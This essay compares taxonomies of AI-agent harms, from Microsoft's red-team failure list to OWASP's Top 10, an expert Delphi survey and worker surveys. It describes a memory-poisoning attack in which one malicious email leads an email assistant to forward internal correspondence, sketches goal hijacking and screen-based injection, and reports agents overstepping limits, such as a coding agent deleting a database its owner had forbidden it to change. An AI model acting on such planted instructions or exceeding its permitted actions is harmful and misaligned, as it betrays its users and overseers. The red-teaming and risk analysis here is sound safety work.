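The whitepaper includes one experiment, on memory poisoning. Memory poisoning is an existing security failure in which an attacker gets an agent to remember a malicious instruction, and the agent follows it later. A group led by Severi built an email assistant with a memory on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and sent it one malicious email. They then sent 30 ordinary emails, ten of which were about internal software and needed a reply. The attack succeeded if the assistant forwarded its correspondence about the software to an outsider.

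It did so for four of the ten emails, and didn't check its memory before replying to the other six. The researchers then changed its standing instructions to encourage it to check there first, which should have made it better at its job but also raised the attack's success rate above 80%. The assistant handled unrelated emails normally throughout, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect anything.

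Ten emails and one assistant are too few to reliably estimate how often such attacks would work. Microsoft's researchers also built the system they attacked. The experiment shows that the failure is possible and gives a plausible reason why better use of memory could make it worse. For most other entries, the 2025 whitepaper gives only a short scenario.

### The June 2026 revision

Microsoft gives four reasons for revising the list. The first is the rapid spread of open-source agent frameworks, whose code anyone can use and change. One of these frameworks, OpenClaw, launched in January 2026, and people used it to create more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours. An audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities, and within a week more than 1,800 installations were leaking passwords or similar credentials. OpenClaw's marketplace contained 336 malicious add-ons.

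The second is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which became the usual standard for connecting models to outside software. In 2025 security researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in products related to it. The third is that agents that operate a computer through its screen moved from research into ordinary use. The fourth is the team's year of testing.

Microsoft added seven failure modes:

- **Agentic supply chain compromise:** a tool or add-on from outside contains written instructions that change what the agent does.
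- **Goal hijacking:** an attacker's instructions look like part of the task but redirect the agent to a different goal, without fully taking it over.
- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it doesn't have, and the agent in charge believes it.
- **Visual attack on a computer-use agent:** something on the screen looks harmless to a person but contains instructions for the agent.
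- **Session context contamination:** information that an attacker introduces early in a long task distorts the agent's later decisions.
- **MCP and plugin abuse:** an attacker exploits the protocols that connect an agent to its tools.
- **Capability or architecture disclosure:** an agent reveals how it works, which helps an attacker plan.

Several of these additions overlap with entries in the first version. Microsoft says it separated goal hijacking from agent compromise because the 2025 entry didn't sufficiently distinguish how an attacker gets in from what the attacker wants. Plugin abuse extends an older entry on compromised tools, written before the industry had settled on common protocols. Inter-agent trust escalation has much in common with impersonation. The visual attack is the most clearly new, and Microsoft says it had no meaningful precedent in the first version.

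More detail still helps people who use the list to plan tests. A tester who sees a single heading for compromised agents might try only one method of attack, but with separate headings would have reason to test each. Microsoft now wants all seven to be mandatory for red teams. It describes the taxonomy as a tool for thinking about threats, not a compliance checklist, though mandatory tests are quite close to a checklist.

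### Which predictions failed

Microsoft says the year of testing "confirmed some predictions, falsified others" and revealed failures that nobody on the team had anticipated. In its account of the revision, it doesn't name the falsified predictions or mention removing any entries.

Testing confirmed some of the warnings that Bryan and colleagues gave in 2025. They had warned about agents that escape human approval, and the testers exploited this failure more consistently than any other. In several tests, an attack ran from beginning to end without anyone doing anything after starting the agent. Prompt injection, another failure they had warned about, remained the testers' most reliable way into a system. The testers often combined it with memory poisoning, as in the email experiment.

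All three of these failures come from the existing security cell. Microsoft reports no results for the six novel security failures of 2025, so some of the failed predictions may have been among them. But this is weak evidence, because a short announcement would tend to focus on the most successful attacks. Microsoft also added inter-agent trust escalation, which suggests that the team still took systems with several agents seriously.

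Testers can't refute an expert's claim that a failure could happen, because even if they can't produce it, the next attempt might succeed. They could refute a stronger claim, such as that a failure is common or that a certain kind of agent is especially prone to it. The 2025 whitepaper contains few such claims. If the team had published even rough occurrence scores in 2025, readers could have compared its expectations with its results.

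Microsoft reports that testers got past human approval at "very high frequency" and succeeded with prompt injection and memory poisoning at "high frequency". It doesn't say how many agents they tested, how many attempts they made or how many failed, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. The announcement is still reasonable evidence that skilled attackers can cause these failures in agents people use.

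### Seven additions, all about security

None of the seven additions is a safety failure, although 11 of the 27 entries in the 2025 list were. At the same proportion, about three of the seven would have been. Either the new weaknesses in agents are mostly security weaknesses, or the team found security failures because it was looking for them.

The additions probably reflect what happened to agents. Three of Microsoft's four reasons concern changes in the industry, and people outside the company found vulnerabilities in OpenClaw and MCP products independently of its red team. New connections between agents and other software create new ways to attack them, so a list of failures should grow fastest there. The red team's remit also extends beyond attackers. Microsoft says the framework it uses to describe tests covers "adversarial or benign actors" and includes safety findings.

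The safety half of the list may also have needed fewer additions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 recorded incidents, describes two failures that involved no attacker. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted the database of a business whose founder had forbidden any changes. The same year, an Amazon agent that was supposed to fix a bug took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Microsoft didn't need a new category for either case, because its 2025 list already included an agent that deletes a database and one that does far more than anyone asked.

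Red teaming is badly suited to finding many safety failures. A tester can check in an afternoon whether an agent will reveal a password, but checking whether a firm's staff have forgotten how to do its accounts would take years and require studying the staff as well as the software. Microsoft's published findings are entirely about attacks, and the company mentions no new round of interviews like the one in 2025.

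Other methods also find different failures. Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents into 12 failure modes according to what went wrong between people and the agent. They checked 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing modes. *MAST*, a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, is based on records of more than 200 runs by groups of agents. It groups failures under three headings, none of which is about attackers. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that about 42% of these failures came from how people had specified the system or task, 37% from agents working at cross purposes and 21% from poor checking.

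The best evidence for this reading is *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study by researchers at Georgia Tech and Microsoft (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026). They collected 163,487 Reddit posts about agents from January 2025 to June 2026, sorted the failures people described into 23 categories, then asked 73 experienced users which ones they had encountered. One of the most common was an agent that kept running, using up time and computing power, without making progress. Exposure of sensitive information was the failure that the fewest participants had encountered.

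Microsoft's 2025 list includes agents that use up resources, but only when an attacker causes it. None of the seven additions covers an agent that wastes its owner's money on its own. Users were complaining about this on Reddit during the months when the red team was testing, so a lack of cases can't explain the gap.

User reports, by contrast, can miss severe failures. Mittal and colleagues found that people considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice, and someone who doesn't notice that their agent has leaked a document may never post about it. Their data also come largely from programmers. So the Reddit study can't show that attacks are rare, just as Microsoft's tests can't show that wasteful agents are rare. Wang and colleagues rely on publicly reported incidents, which probably leave out both unnoticed leaks and agents that waste users' time.

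On balance, changes in the industry explain why Microsoft added these particular security failures, while the choice of method better explains why it added no safety failures. A developer can reasonably treat the seven additions as proven dangers. But the lack of new safety failures doesn't show that the safety half of the 2025 list was complete, or that a year of testing had checked it.

Microsoft has since brought universities and regional experts into its testing through an External Red Team Alliance, which Siva Kumar (2026), who co-wrote the 2025 list, announced in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. The new testers may raise new concerns, though they will still use red teaming. According to Microsoft, two members of the original team, Bryan and Jones, also sat on a review board for a list of agent risks from the security organisation OWASP.

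A change in how security staff think about agents could matter more. In Microsoft's *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, Abdo (2026) compares agents to insiders, the employees and contractors who already have access to a company's systems. Firoz (2026) reports in *Microsoft warns AI agents could pose insider security risks to businesses* that Microsoft expects some agents to behave unpredictably or work together in unexpected ways, and to compromise data without outside interference. Security teams that accept this view would have to look for failures that no attacker caused, including some that Bryan and colleagues had classified as safety failures.

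## Expert panels and drafting committees

Microsoft's red team decided for itself which failures belonged on its list. A list with hundreds of contributors needs rules for whose opinions count, how to combine them and what to do when they conflict. Saeri and colleagues set out such rules in detail in their Delphi study of 272 experts. The study covers AI in general, but several of its 24 risks apply closely to agents, and one is specifically about groups of agents. Drafting committees also combine many people's views, but they produce an agreed text rather than ratings.

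### How the Delphi study worked

To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research or policy on AI risk, and most had both. The researchers found people through their own database, participants' recommendations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. They could track responses only from the first two routes, through which 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

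In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them in comments. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with the anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. In November they did the same with the October results. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor, and reading other people's reasons can clear up disagreements that come from misunderstanding a question. One expert first rated schools and universities "minimally vulnerable" to multi-agent risks, then changed the rating to "highly vulnerable" after reading the comments. Others kept their positions, including one who wrote that the group's view of who is responsible for security flaws "doesn't reflect reality".

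Two details of the procedure may have influenced the answers. The experts received AI-generated summaries of the comments as well as the comments themselves, so a poor summary could have misled them. The later forms came with each person's earlier answers filled in, which saved time but made it easier to leave them unchanged.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. In the three categories most closely related to AI agents, 109 experts rated multi-agent risks, 125 rated AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, and 127 rated loss of human agency. All the experts could also answer a question about which three risks worried them most.

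### From probabilities to a severity score

The severity scale runs from 1 to 5 and covers ten areas of harm, including privacy, civil rights and damage to the environment. These are the levels for two of the ten.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
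| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, told them to use the highest level that applied.

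The experts rated a risk by its effect on the whole world. The theft of the joiner's £2,400 would be negligible on this scale, but about 30 million thefts of that size would together be catastrophic.

To get a mean severity, multiply each level by its probability and add the results. The two distributions below are invented.

| Risk | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean severity |
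|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that pay false invoices | 5% | 10% | 40% | 35% | 10% | 3.35 |
| Agents that resist being switched off | 20% | 20% | 25% | 15% | 20% | 2.95 |

The first risk has a mean of 0.05 + 0.20 + 1.20 + 1.40 + 0.50 = 3.35. This is higher than the second risk's mean, even though the second is twice as likely to be catastrophic, because the second is also much more likely to cause little or no harm. Someone who wants to prevent disasters should therefore look at the last column of probabilities as well as the mean.

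The mean also treats every step on the scale as equal, although the step from 1 to 2 can be a few dollars and the step from 4 to 5 is at least $90 billion. Mean severity is useful for ranking risks but isn't an estimate of the damage.

Experts did this for each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept the second description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would influence the answers. They accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies as a result.

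### Eighteen possible catastrophes

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. These five risks had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
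| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within the five means little, since only 0.05 separates first from last. With mitigations, all 24 risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 5%, and five were above 10%: the three in the table at 11% or 12%, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

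These figures don't imply that at least one catastrophe is almost certain, because the 24 risks are not independent and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about their combined probability. Some of the risks cause others. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company rushed out a model that then helped someone build a biological weapon, the same deaths could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and governance failure.

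A catastrophe on this scale can also be made up of many smaller financial losses. Several experts pointed out that losses of $20 billion a year add up to $100 billion over five years, and that AI-assisted scams had already reached that rate. Another calculated that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would lose enough to reach the threshold if they were out of work for a year, even if society as a whole was better off. At least some of the answers behind the "18 of 24" figure therefore refer to losses like these rather than to a million deaths.

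The question about the three most worrying risks produced a different ranking. Overreliance and unsafe use, the category that includes material dependence on an assistant, ranked 8th for worry but 20th for severity. The researchers suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what concerned people. Dependence fits this explanation, because it builds up slowly and none of the ten areas of harm describes it well.

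### The categories closest to agents

The experts estimated that mitigations would reduce the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals by 8 percentage points, from about 17% under business as usual to 9%. The business-as-usual estimate was higher than that for false information, although false information had a higher mean severity. The experts evidently expected false information to do considerable damage in almost any case, but were less sure that AI pursuing its own goals would do any.

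Multi-agent risks and loss of human agency ranked outside the top five for severity. With mitigations, each had a 5% to 10% chance of catastrophe.

In the comments, one expert described a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while working through its own list of subtasks, and asked what would happen if an agent did the same to airline passenger records. Another expected many narrow systems that each cause limited economic or social damage, and so gave less weight to the extremes than someone worried about a single superintelligence would.

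Several experts treated multi-agent risks as a way for other harms to happen. One feared that people would lose track of millions of agents while depending on them too heavily to switch them off, and chose loss of human agency as the main worry. Another called groups of agents more of a "catalyst" than a risk in their own right. A third used the multi-agent category's number for "ineffective alignment of AI with human values and goals", which belongs to a different category. If experts were unsure where one category ended and the next began, small differences between the scores for these three categories shouldn't count for much.

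The panel was clearer about who should act. For nearly every risk, experts rated the responsibility of general-purpose model developers at a median of 4 or 5 out of 5, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored similarly. Members of the public affected by AI scored only 2 or 3, although experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 practices are mainly the responsibility of deployers.

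Some panellists would have sided with OpenAI. One argued that deployers should answer for privacy because they control which data an agent receives and how long anyone keeps it. Another compared developers to knife manufacturers, who can prevent stabbings only by making blunt knives. More evidence might not settle this, because people can agree on what each party did and still disagree about who should have prevented the harm.

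### Could the experts add a missing harm?

Many Delphi studies start with an open round in which experts suggest what later rounds should cover. This one started with 24 fixed categories and had no step for adding more, so the panel could rank harms but had little opportunity to add new ones.

Saeri and colleagues say that more categories would have made the survey too long, because it already asked about the severity of each risk in two scenarios, the vulnerability of seven kinds of people and organisations and 14 economic sectors, and who was responsible. They chose the AI Risk Repository's categories because these were the most comprehensive available, and say the categories were designed to cover everything without overlapping. But they acknowledge that some do overlap, and that a broad category can hide important differences. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, covers both a government's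 autonomous weapons and one person misusing an ordinary chatbot.

Experts used the comment boxes to object to the survey's design. One asked for a new category of participant for people who are refused a loan or a job because of someone else's AI system, though the existing category "affected stakeholder" seems to include them. Another wanted a level above catastrophic. A third asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, which falls in a gap between levels 4 and 5.

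No expert proposes a whole new risk in the published comments. But the researchers published only three to five comments for most risks, and one of their criteria was that a comment should reflect a pattern across several experts. They would probably have left out a harm that only one expert had thought of, so the published comments can't show whether every expert was satisfied with the 24 categories.

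### Calibration and the problem of AI welfare

Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts know about AI risks but have no record of accurate forecasting, so events they give a 10% chance may not happen about 10% of the time. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best generalist forecasters do. The experts in this study also rated only their own subjects, which may have made them more worried. The researchers describe the results as summaries of belief, not as real-world frequencies.

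Comparison with other forecasts doesn't settle the matter. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths rather than 1 million. The researchers also report that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms, which is only somewhat reassuring because a 2% chance and a 20% chance also differ by a factor of ten.

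Averages also don't show how far experts disagreed. If half a panel puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other half at 39%, the average is 20%, an estimate nobody on the panel gave. For vulnerability and responsibility, the study counted answers as a consensus only if at least 90% were within one point of the median and most matched it exactly. It had no such test for severity, and the experts differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe.

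These doubts matter because the researchers draw strong conclusions from the numbers. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. The full paper cites American dam guidelines as examples. Engineers can check estimates for dams against records of past failures, but nobody has comparable records for AI agents. The ratings are a good reason to investigate a risk, but a weak basis for treating 10% as a precise limit.

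The severity scale's levels may also be inconsistent across areas of harm. The scale counts "authoritarian lock-in" the same as a million deaths, but the researchers suspect it could be closer to 100 million. They tested the scale on six people beforehand and raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion every year. This change created the gap that the expert complained about.

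AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could themselves be harmed, fits the scale worst because the ten areas of harm are about people, institutions and the environment. The researchers told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights to AI systems, which many found difficult. One expert thought there was almost certainly no risk, but that in the very unlikely case that there was, the suffering could far exceed that of all factory farming. Others instead rated the harm people might do to themselves by wrongly believing that AI has feelings.

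The researchers left AI welfare out of the main charts and warn against reading its low scores as a judgement that it is unimportant. But they include it in their claim that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, which would have been safer if limited to the other 23.

### OWASP's ten threats to agents

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its top ten lists of security weaknesses in software. Volunteers do much of its work. Its project on generative AI had more than 30,000 members by September 2026, according to OWASP (2026).

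The project published *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, which lists 15 threats, in February 2025 and released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications that December. OWASP (2025) describes more than a year of research, review and refinement, with input from over 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies. The result was then evaluated by a review board whose members included people from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names Apostol Vassilev of NIST and Hyrum Anderson of Cisco among the board's members.

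The ten entries are:

- goal hijacking;
- misuse of the tools an agent can operate;
- abuse of an agent's identity or permissions;
- weaknesses in components from outside suppliers;
- unexpected execution of code;
- poisoning of an agent's memory or context;
- insecure communication between agents;
- failures that spread from one agent to others;
- exploitation of people's trust in agents;
- rogue agents.

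Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes rogue agents as compromised agents that are misaligned or act against their original purpose. This is narrower than the Delphi study's category of AI that pursues its own goals, because a training mistake can cause that behavior without any attacker. The joiner's theft fits easily under goal hijacking, but the bookkeeper's job falls outside a list about security.

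Contributors to a fixed-length list have to choose which threats to leave out. For OWASP's first list on language-model applications, in 2023, they proposed 43 threats and reduced them to ten over several rounds of voting. The 15 agent threats of February 2025 included attacks that exhaust an agent's computing resources and attacks that overwhelm the people who approve its actions, but neither has its own heading in the agent Top 10. Unlike a top-ten list, a Delphi study can show that a risk came 11th and how narrowly it missed.

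Members of a review board can settle disagreements about an entry by discussing a better wording, which is useful when a definition is muddled. But a confident or well-known reviewer may have more influence than the others, which a Delphi panel's anonymous ratings are meant to prevent.

John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the work on agents, rejects the idea that the list is speculative. Tenable quotes him describing its ten entries as "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters". Past attacks are better evidence than imagined ones that a threat is real, but whether the threat belongs in the top ten also depends on how often it occurs and how much damage it does.

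### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began with an agreement between governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. A group of writers drafts the text. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations gives technical feedback, and other specialists review drafts.

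Governments choose the panel but don't approve the text line by line, so the writers decide what goes in. Their task is to summarise the evidence, including where researchers disagree, so they don't have to settle every dispute. They can include a contested harm, such as loss of control over AI, without giving it a probability. Readers learn why experts disagree but not how many hold each view.

The 2026 edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It has no separate category for agents. They appear mainly in the discussion of loss of control and under malfunctions, where the concern is that people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm when an agent acts alone. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy, so this category covers the bookkeeper's case, but as an effect of AI in general. Unlike the Delphi panel, the writers can change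 these headings between editions, so they can add a newly discovered harm before it appears in another list.

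## Who wrote the lists and who was not asked

The Delphi study and the International AI Safety Report drew on many more people than the earlier lists, but the members of a large group can still have similar jobs and worries. The title pages and acknowledgements of the main lists give some idea of who employed the authors, whom they consulted and who paid for the work.

| List | Authors | Employers | Who paid | Advisers |
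|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2023 | 22 | Universities and academic institutes: 14 authors at Cambridge, seven in Canada, one at Berkeley | Charities, a British research council and scholarship schemes, for the four authors who name a funder | 11 people thanked for comments |
| Shavit and colleagues, 2023 | 16 | OpenAI | OpenAI, as employer | 24 people thanked for advice and comments |
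| Gabriel and colleagues, 2024 | 57 | Google for 50, Google and a university for two, no link to Google for five | Mainly Google, as employer | Outside experts who gave feedback |
| Bryan and colleagues, 2025 | 27 | Microsoft | Microsoft, as employer | 19 people thanked for discussions |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | 188, many of them panellists | Of 227 panellists with a known type of employer: 156 at universities or other research bodies, nine at frontier AI companies, 30 at other companies, 12 in government, 20 elsewhere | Commonwealth Bank of Australia | 54 more panellists thanked by name |

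Only two of the groups describe their contributors' fields. Gabriel and colleagues mention ethicists, scientists, engineers, designers and developers. The Delphi panel consisted of AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists. Stellenbosch University in South Africa, one author's third affiliation, is the only institution outside Europe and North America on the title pages of the 2023 and 2024 lists.

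Saeri and colleagues published the most about their contributors, so the gaps are easiest to see in their study. About 68% of the panellists were men and 26% were women, which is more balanced than some surveys of AI researchers, where men gave 90% of the answers. Of the 211 panellists whose region is known, 167 came from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Those last five are too few to show whether experts in Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa, which together have about a quarter of the world's population, see the risks differently.

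Under the entry rules, a bookkeeper who had lost work to an agent would not have qualified for the panel on that ground. Only 66 of the 272 panellists claimed expertise in inequality and declining job quality, the category closest to the bookkeeper's case.

The bank that paid for the study reviewed its design and employs two of its 188 authors. It also has an interest in the results, because the panel named finance as one of the three most vulnerable sectors. But Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. Two people could also hardly have changed the ratings of so large a panel.

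### The same names on several lists

Many of the authors knew one another's work, and some worked on more than one list. Shavit and colleagues say their phrase "agentic AI systems" follows "recent literature", and they cite Chan and colleagues. Chan and colleagues had mostly written "agentic algorithmic systems", though they used "agentic AI systems" in their passage on regulation. When they suggested limits on computing power, they also cited earlier work by Yonadav Shavit and Miles Brundage, who were later lead authors of the OpenAI paper.

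The philosopher Seth Lazar commented on both the 2023 papers. Laura Weidinger and Meredith Ringel Morris advised OpenAI and, four months later, helped write the DeepMind study. Yawen Duan helped write the academic paper while at Cambridge and the Delphi paper while at Concordia AI. The Delphi categories also derive partly from the language-model taxonomy that Weidinger led.

The lists share evidence as well as people. Both the academic paper and the DeepMind study cite the video-game experiment with the coin, and Lauro Langosco, who led that experiment, is one of Chan's co-authors. Chan and colleagues also cite work on reward hacking by Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the DeepMind study.

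The security lists are similarly connected. In Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, Pete Bryan writes that the company's red team had the opportunity to help shape OWASP's list. Two of the OWASP entries, on goal hijacking and outside suppliers, match categories that Microsoft added to its own list six months later. The red team had a year of tests to justify the additions, so it may not have copied them. But the presence of goal hijacking on both lists does not show that two separate groups discovered it.

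This isn't improper, since few people were studying agents in 2023 and authors who ignored one another's work would probably have written worse lists. But it is a problem for readers who want to treat agreement between the lists as confirmation.

### What agreement between lists is worth

Most of the agent lists are only partly independent of one another, because their authors read earlier work and also thought for themselves. When two of these lists name the same harm, that is stronger evidence than one list naming it, but weaker evidence than two fully independent lists would provide.

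Suppose half of the harms people can imagine will happen, and a competent group lists 60% of those and 20% of the rest. A harm on the group's list then has a 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75% chance of happening.

Suppose a second, equally competent group puts the same harm on its list. If it worked independently, the chance rises from 75% to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.04), or 90%. If it copied half its decisions from the first group and made the rest independently, the chance rises only to 80%. If it copied everything, the chance stays at 75%.

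These percentages are invented, and nobody knows how much the real authors relied on one another. But the example shows that a little independent work adds more evidence than another list by people who have read the first. Microsoft's tests of real agents are better evidence that prompt injection is dangerous than agreement among any number of authors.

The same reasoning applies to omissions. If several connected groups leave out a harm, they may all have considered it and found it unimportant, or they may all have learned about the subject from people who never mentioned it. Asking someone with different experience, such as a bookkeeper or a benefits adviser, would be more useful than asking another AI researcher, who is unlikely to settle which explanation is right.

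### Does the employer shape the list?

Lazar advised on both 2023 papers, which allows a rough comparison between a university list and a company list. OpenAI's authors knew that Chan and colleagues had listed the growing power of technology companies, but left it out of their own list. They may have thought it was outside their subject, or they may have been less inclined to discuss it because they worked for one of those companies.

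An employer can influence a list without asking anyone to delete an entry. Staff usually study the questions the company needs answered, and they can most easily consult coworkers or others in the same industry. Even the outsiders Bryan and colleagues interviewed worked on agents.

An employer's commercial plans can also put authors in an awkward position. Hendrix (2024) points out in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants* that the DeepMind study appeared weeks before Google's annual product event, where chief executive Sundar Pichai described AI agents as an opportunity and gave shopping as his first example. Most of the study's authors were assessing a type of product their employer was about to promote.

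Iason Gabriel, who led the study, defended the role of developers in his interview with Hendrix. He said that people who build the technology have a privileged "epistemic position" because they know something about what it will look like before anyone else does. He thinks this makes them responsible for working out the possible consequences. The argument is convincing for technical failures, since an engineer with access to an unreleased assistant can find faults that outsiders can't. It is less convincing for effects on work or family life. The bookkeeper knows better than an engineer which parts of the job depend on knowing the suppliers, even if the engineer knows what the joiner's assistant will be able to do next year.

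Another defence is that company authors do name harms their employers would cause, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their lists simply protect the company. The OpenAI paper and the DeepMind study both discuss workers losing their jobs, an obvious objection to selling agents. Chan and colleagues, who were not selling agents, do not list job loss. The DeepMind study also describes developers who profit at their users' expense.

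The DeepMind study also has a critic of the industry among its authors. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, is one of the five with no link to Google. She told Hendrix that the incentives in commercial AI are "misaligned with the outcomes that we're seeking", and that companies had introduced AI into schools and the arts without consulting the people affected. She blamed a lack of incentives for developers to accept a duty of care to users and society, rather than bad motives, and said regulation or public resistance may have to supply those incentives.

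Universities are also subject to outside interests. Chan and colleagues cite *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), in which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare technology companies' influence on academia to that of the tobacco industry. Chan and colleagues thank funders including Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, which have both supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. Their paper's section on unidentified harms discusses systems that might seek power over people. A critic could attribute that discussion to the funders' influence, just as one could attribute OpenAI's omission to its own interests, but would have no better evidence for it.

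A proper test would give the same task and method to people with different employers. The Delphi study comes closest, because everyone answered the same questions. But only nine of its panellists came from companies that build the most advanced AI models. The average panellist claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks, so perhaps three of the nine rated any particular risk, which is too few to show much when compared with the rest of the panel.

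The clearest difference is over who should act. OpenAI's authors mostly named deployers, whereas the panel assembled by Saeri and colleagues, which had few members from leading developers, held developers highly responsible. One panellist wanted the emphasis on "upstream" actors and compared them to social media platforms that spread misinformation. The two groups were answering different questions, so this doesn't prove that employment caused the difference. Still, there is stronger evidence that experts' employers influence how they divide responsibility than that employers keep harms off the lists.

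### Asking workers and the public

Some researchers have asked people who are not AI experts. In *Particip-AI* (2024), Mun, Jiang and colleagues asked 295 people from varied backgrounds to suggest uses for AI and imagine what harm each might do. Participants also considered what might go wrong if nobody developed the use they had suggested. Lists of harms seldom address that question, although it matters to people who would benefit from a tool that doesn't exist yet. The harms participants raised included distrust of AI and of institutions. The study was about AI in general and took place before most people had used an agent.

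Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked more specific questions about agents at work. The Stanford University team surveyed American workers between January and May 2025 through the recruitment sites Prolific and Upwork and the professional network LinkedIn. After dropping occupations with fewer than ten participants, they had answers from 1,500 people in 104 occupations, covering 844 tasks done on a computer.

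The survey began with a short spoken interview about the person's work and views on AI. Participants then rated only tasks they knew. For each task, they first thought about how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared losing their job, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do the whole task for them. Another question used the researchers' Human Agency Scale, where the agent handles the task alone at level 1, the person and agent are equal partners at level 3, and the agent can't function without continuous human involvement at level 5.

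The researchers also recruited 52 AI experts to judge what agents could do at the time. At least two experts rated each task. They agreed only moderately, scoring a little over 0.5 on a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Workers were more favourable to agents than a list of harms might suggest. For 46.1% of the tasks, their average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, meaning that they favoured automation. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. They were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or associated with losing their job. The joiner's bookkeeper, for example, might be happy for an agent to match receipts to payments but still want to phone the supplier about a late delivery.

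### What workers feared

When Shao and colleagues asked people how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. The researchers used a language model to sort these answers by topic. The last column below shows their figures converted into shares of everyone surveyed.

| Concern | Share of those with negative feelings | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
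| AI is inaccurate, incapable or unreliable | 45.0% | About 13% |
| AI will replace people in their jobs | 23.0% | About 6% |
| AI lacks human qualities or abilities | 16.3% | About 5% |

The 6% figure counts workers who brought up fears for their jobs unprompted when asked how they would use AI, so it doesn't measure how many workers have those fears. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that workers might also hold back honest answers because they are worried about job security or surveillance.

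Experts had already listed unreliable agents and lost jobs. Workers mainly added what people might lose while keeping their jobs, such as the "human touch", creative control and the power to make decisions. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automation for only 17.1% of tasks. One participant wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but ruled out "content creation". A designer who spends the day correcting an agent's drafts has lost the part of the work that made it worth doing, but would not be counted as displaced because they still have a salary.

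Workers and experts also disagreed about how much human involvement tasks require. Their ratings matched for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and a lower one for the remaining quarter. In five of the ten occupations with the widest disagreement, experts thought agents could mostly work alone. Editors were the only group who mostly chose level 5, whereas the experts reserved it for mathematicians and aerospace engineers.

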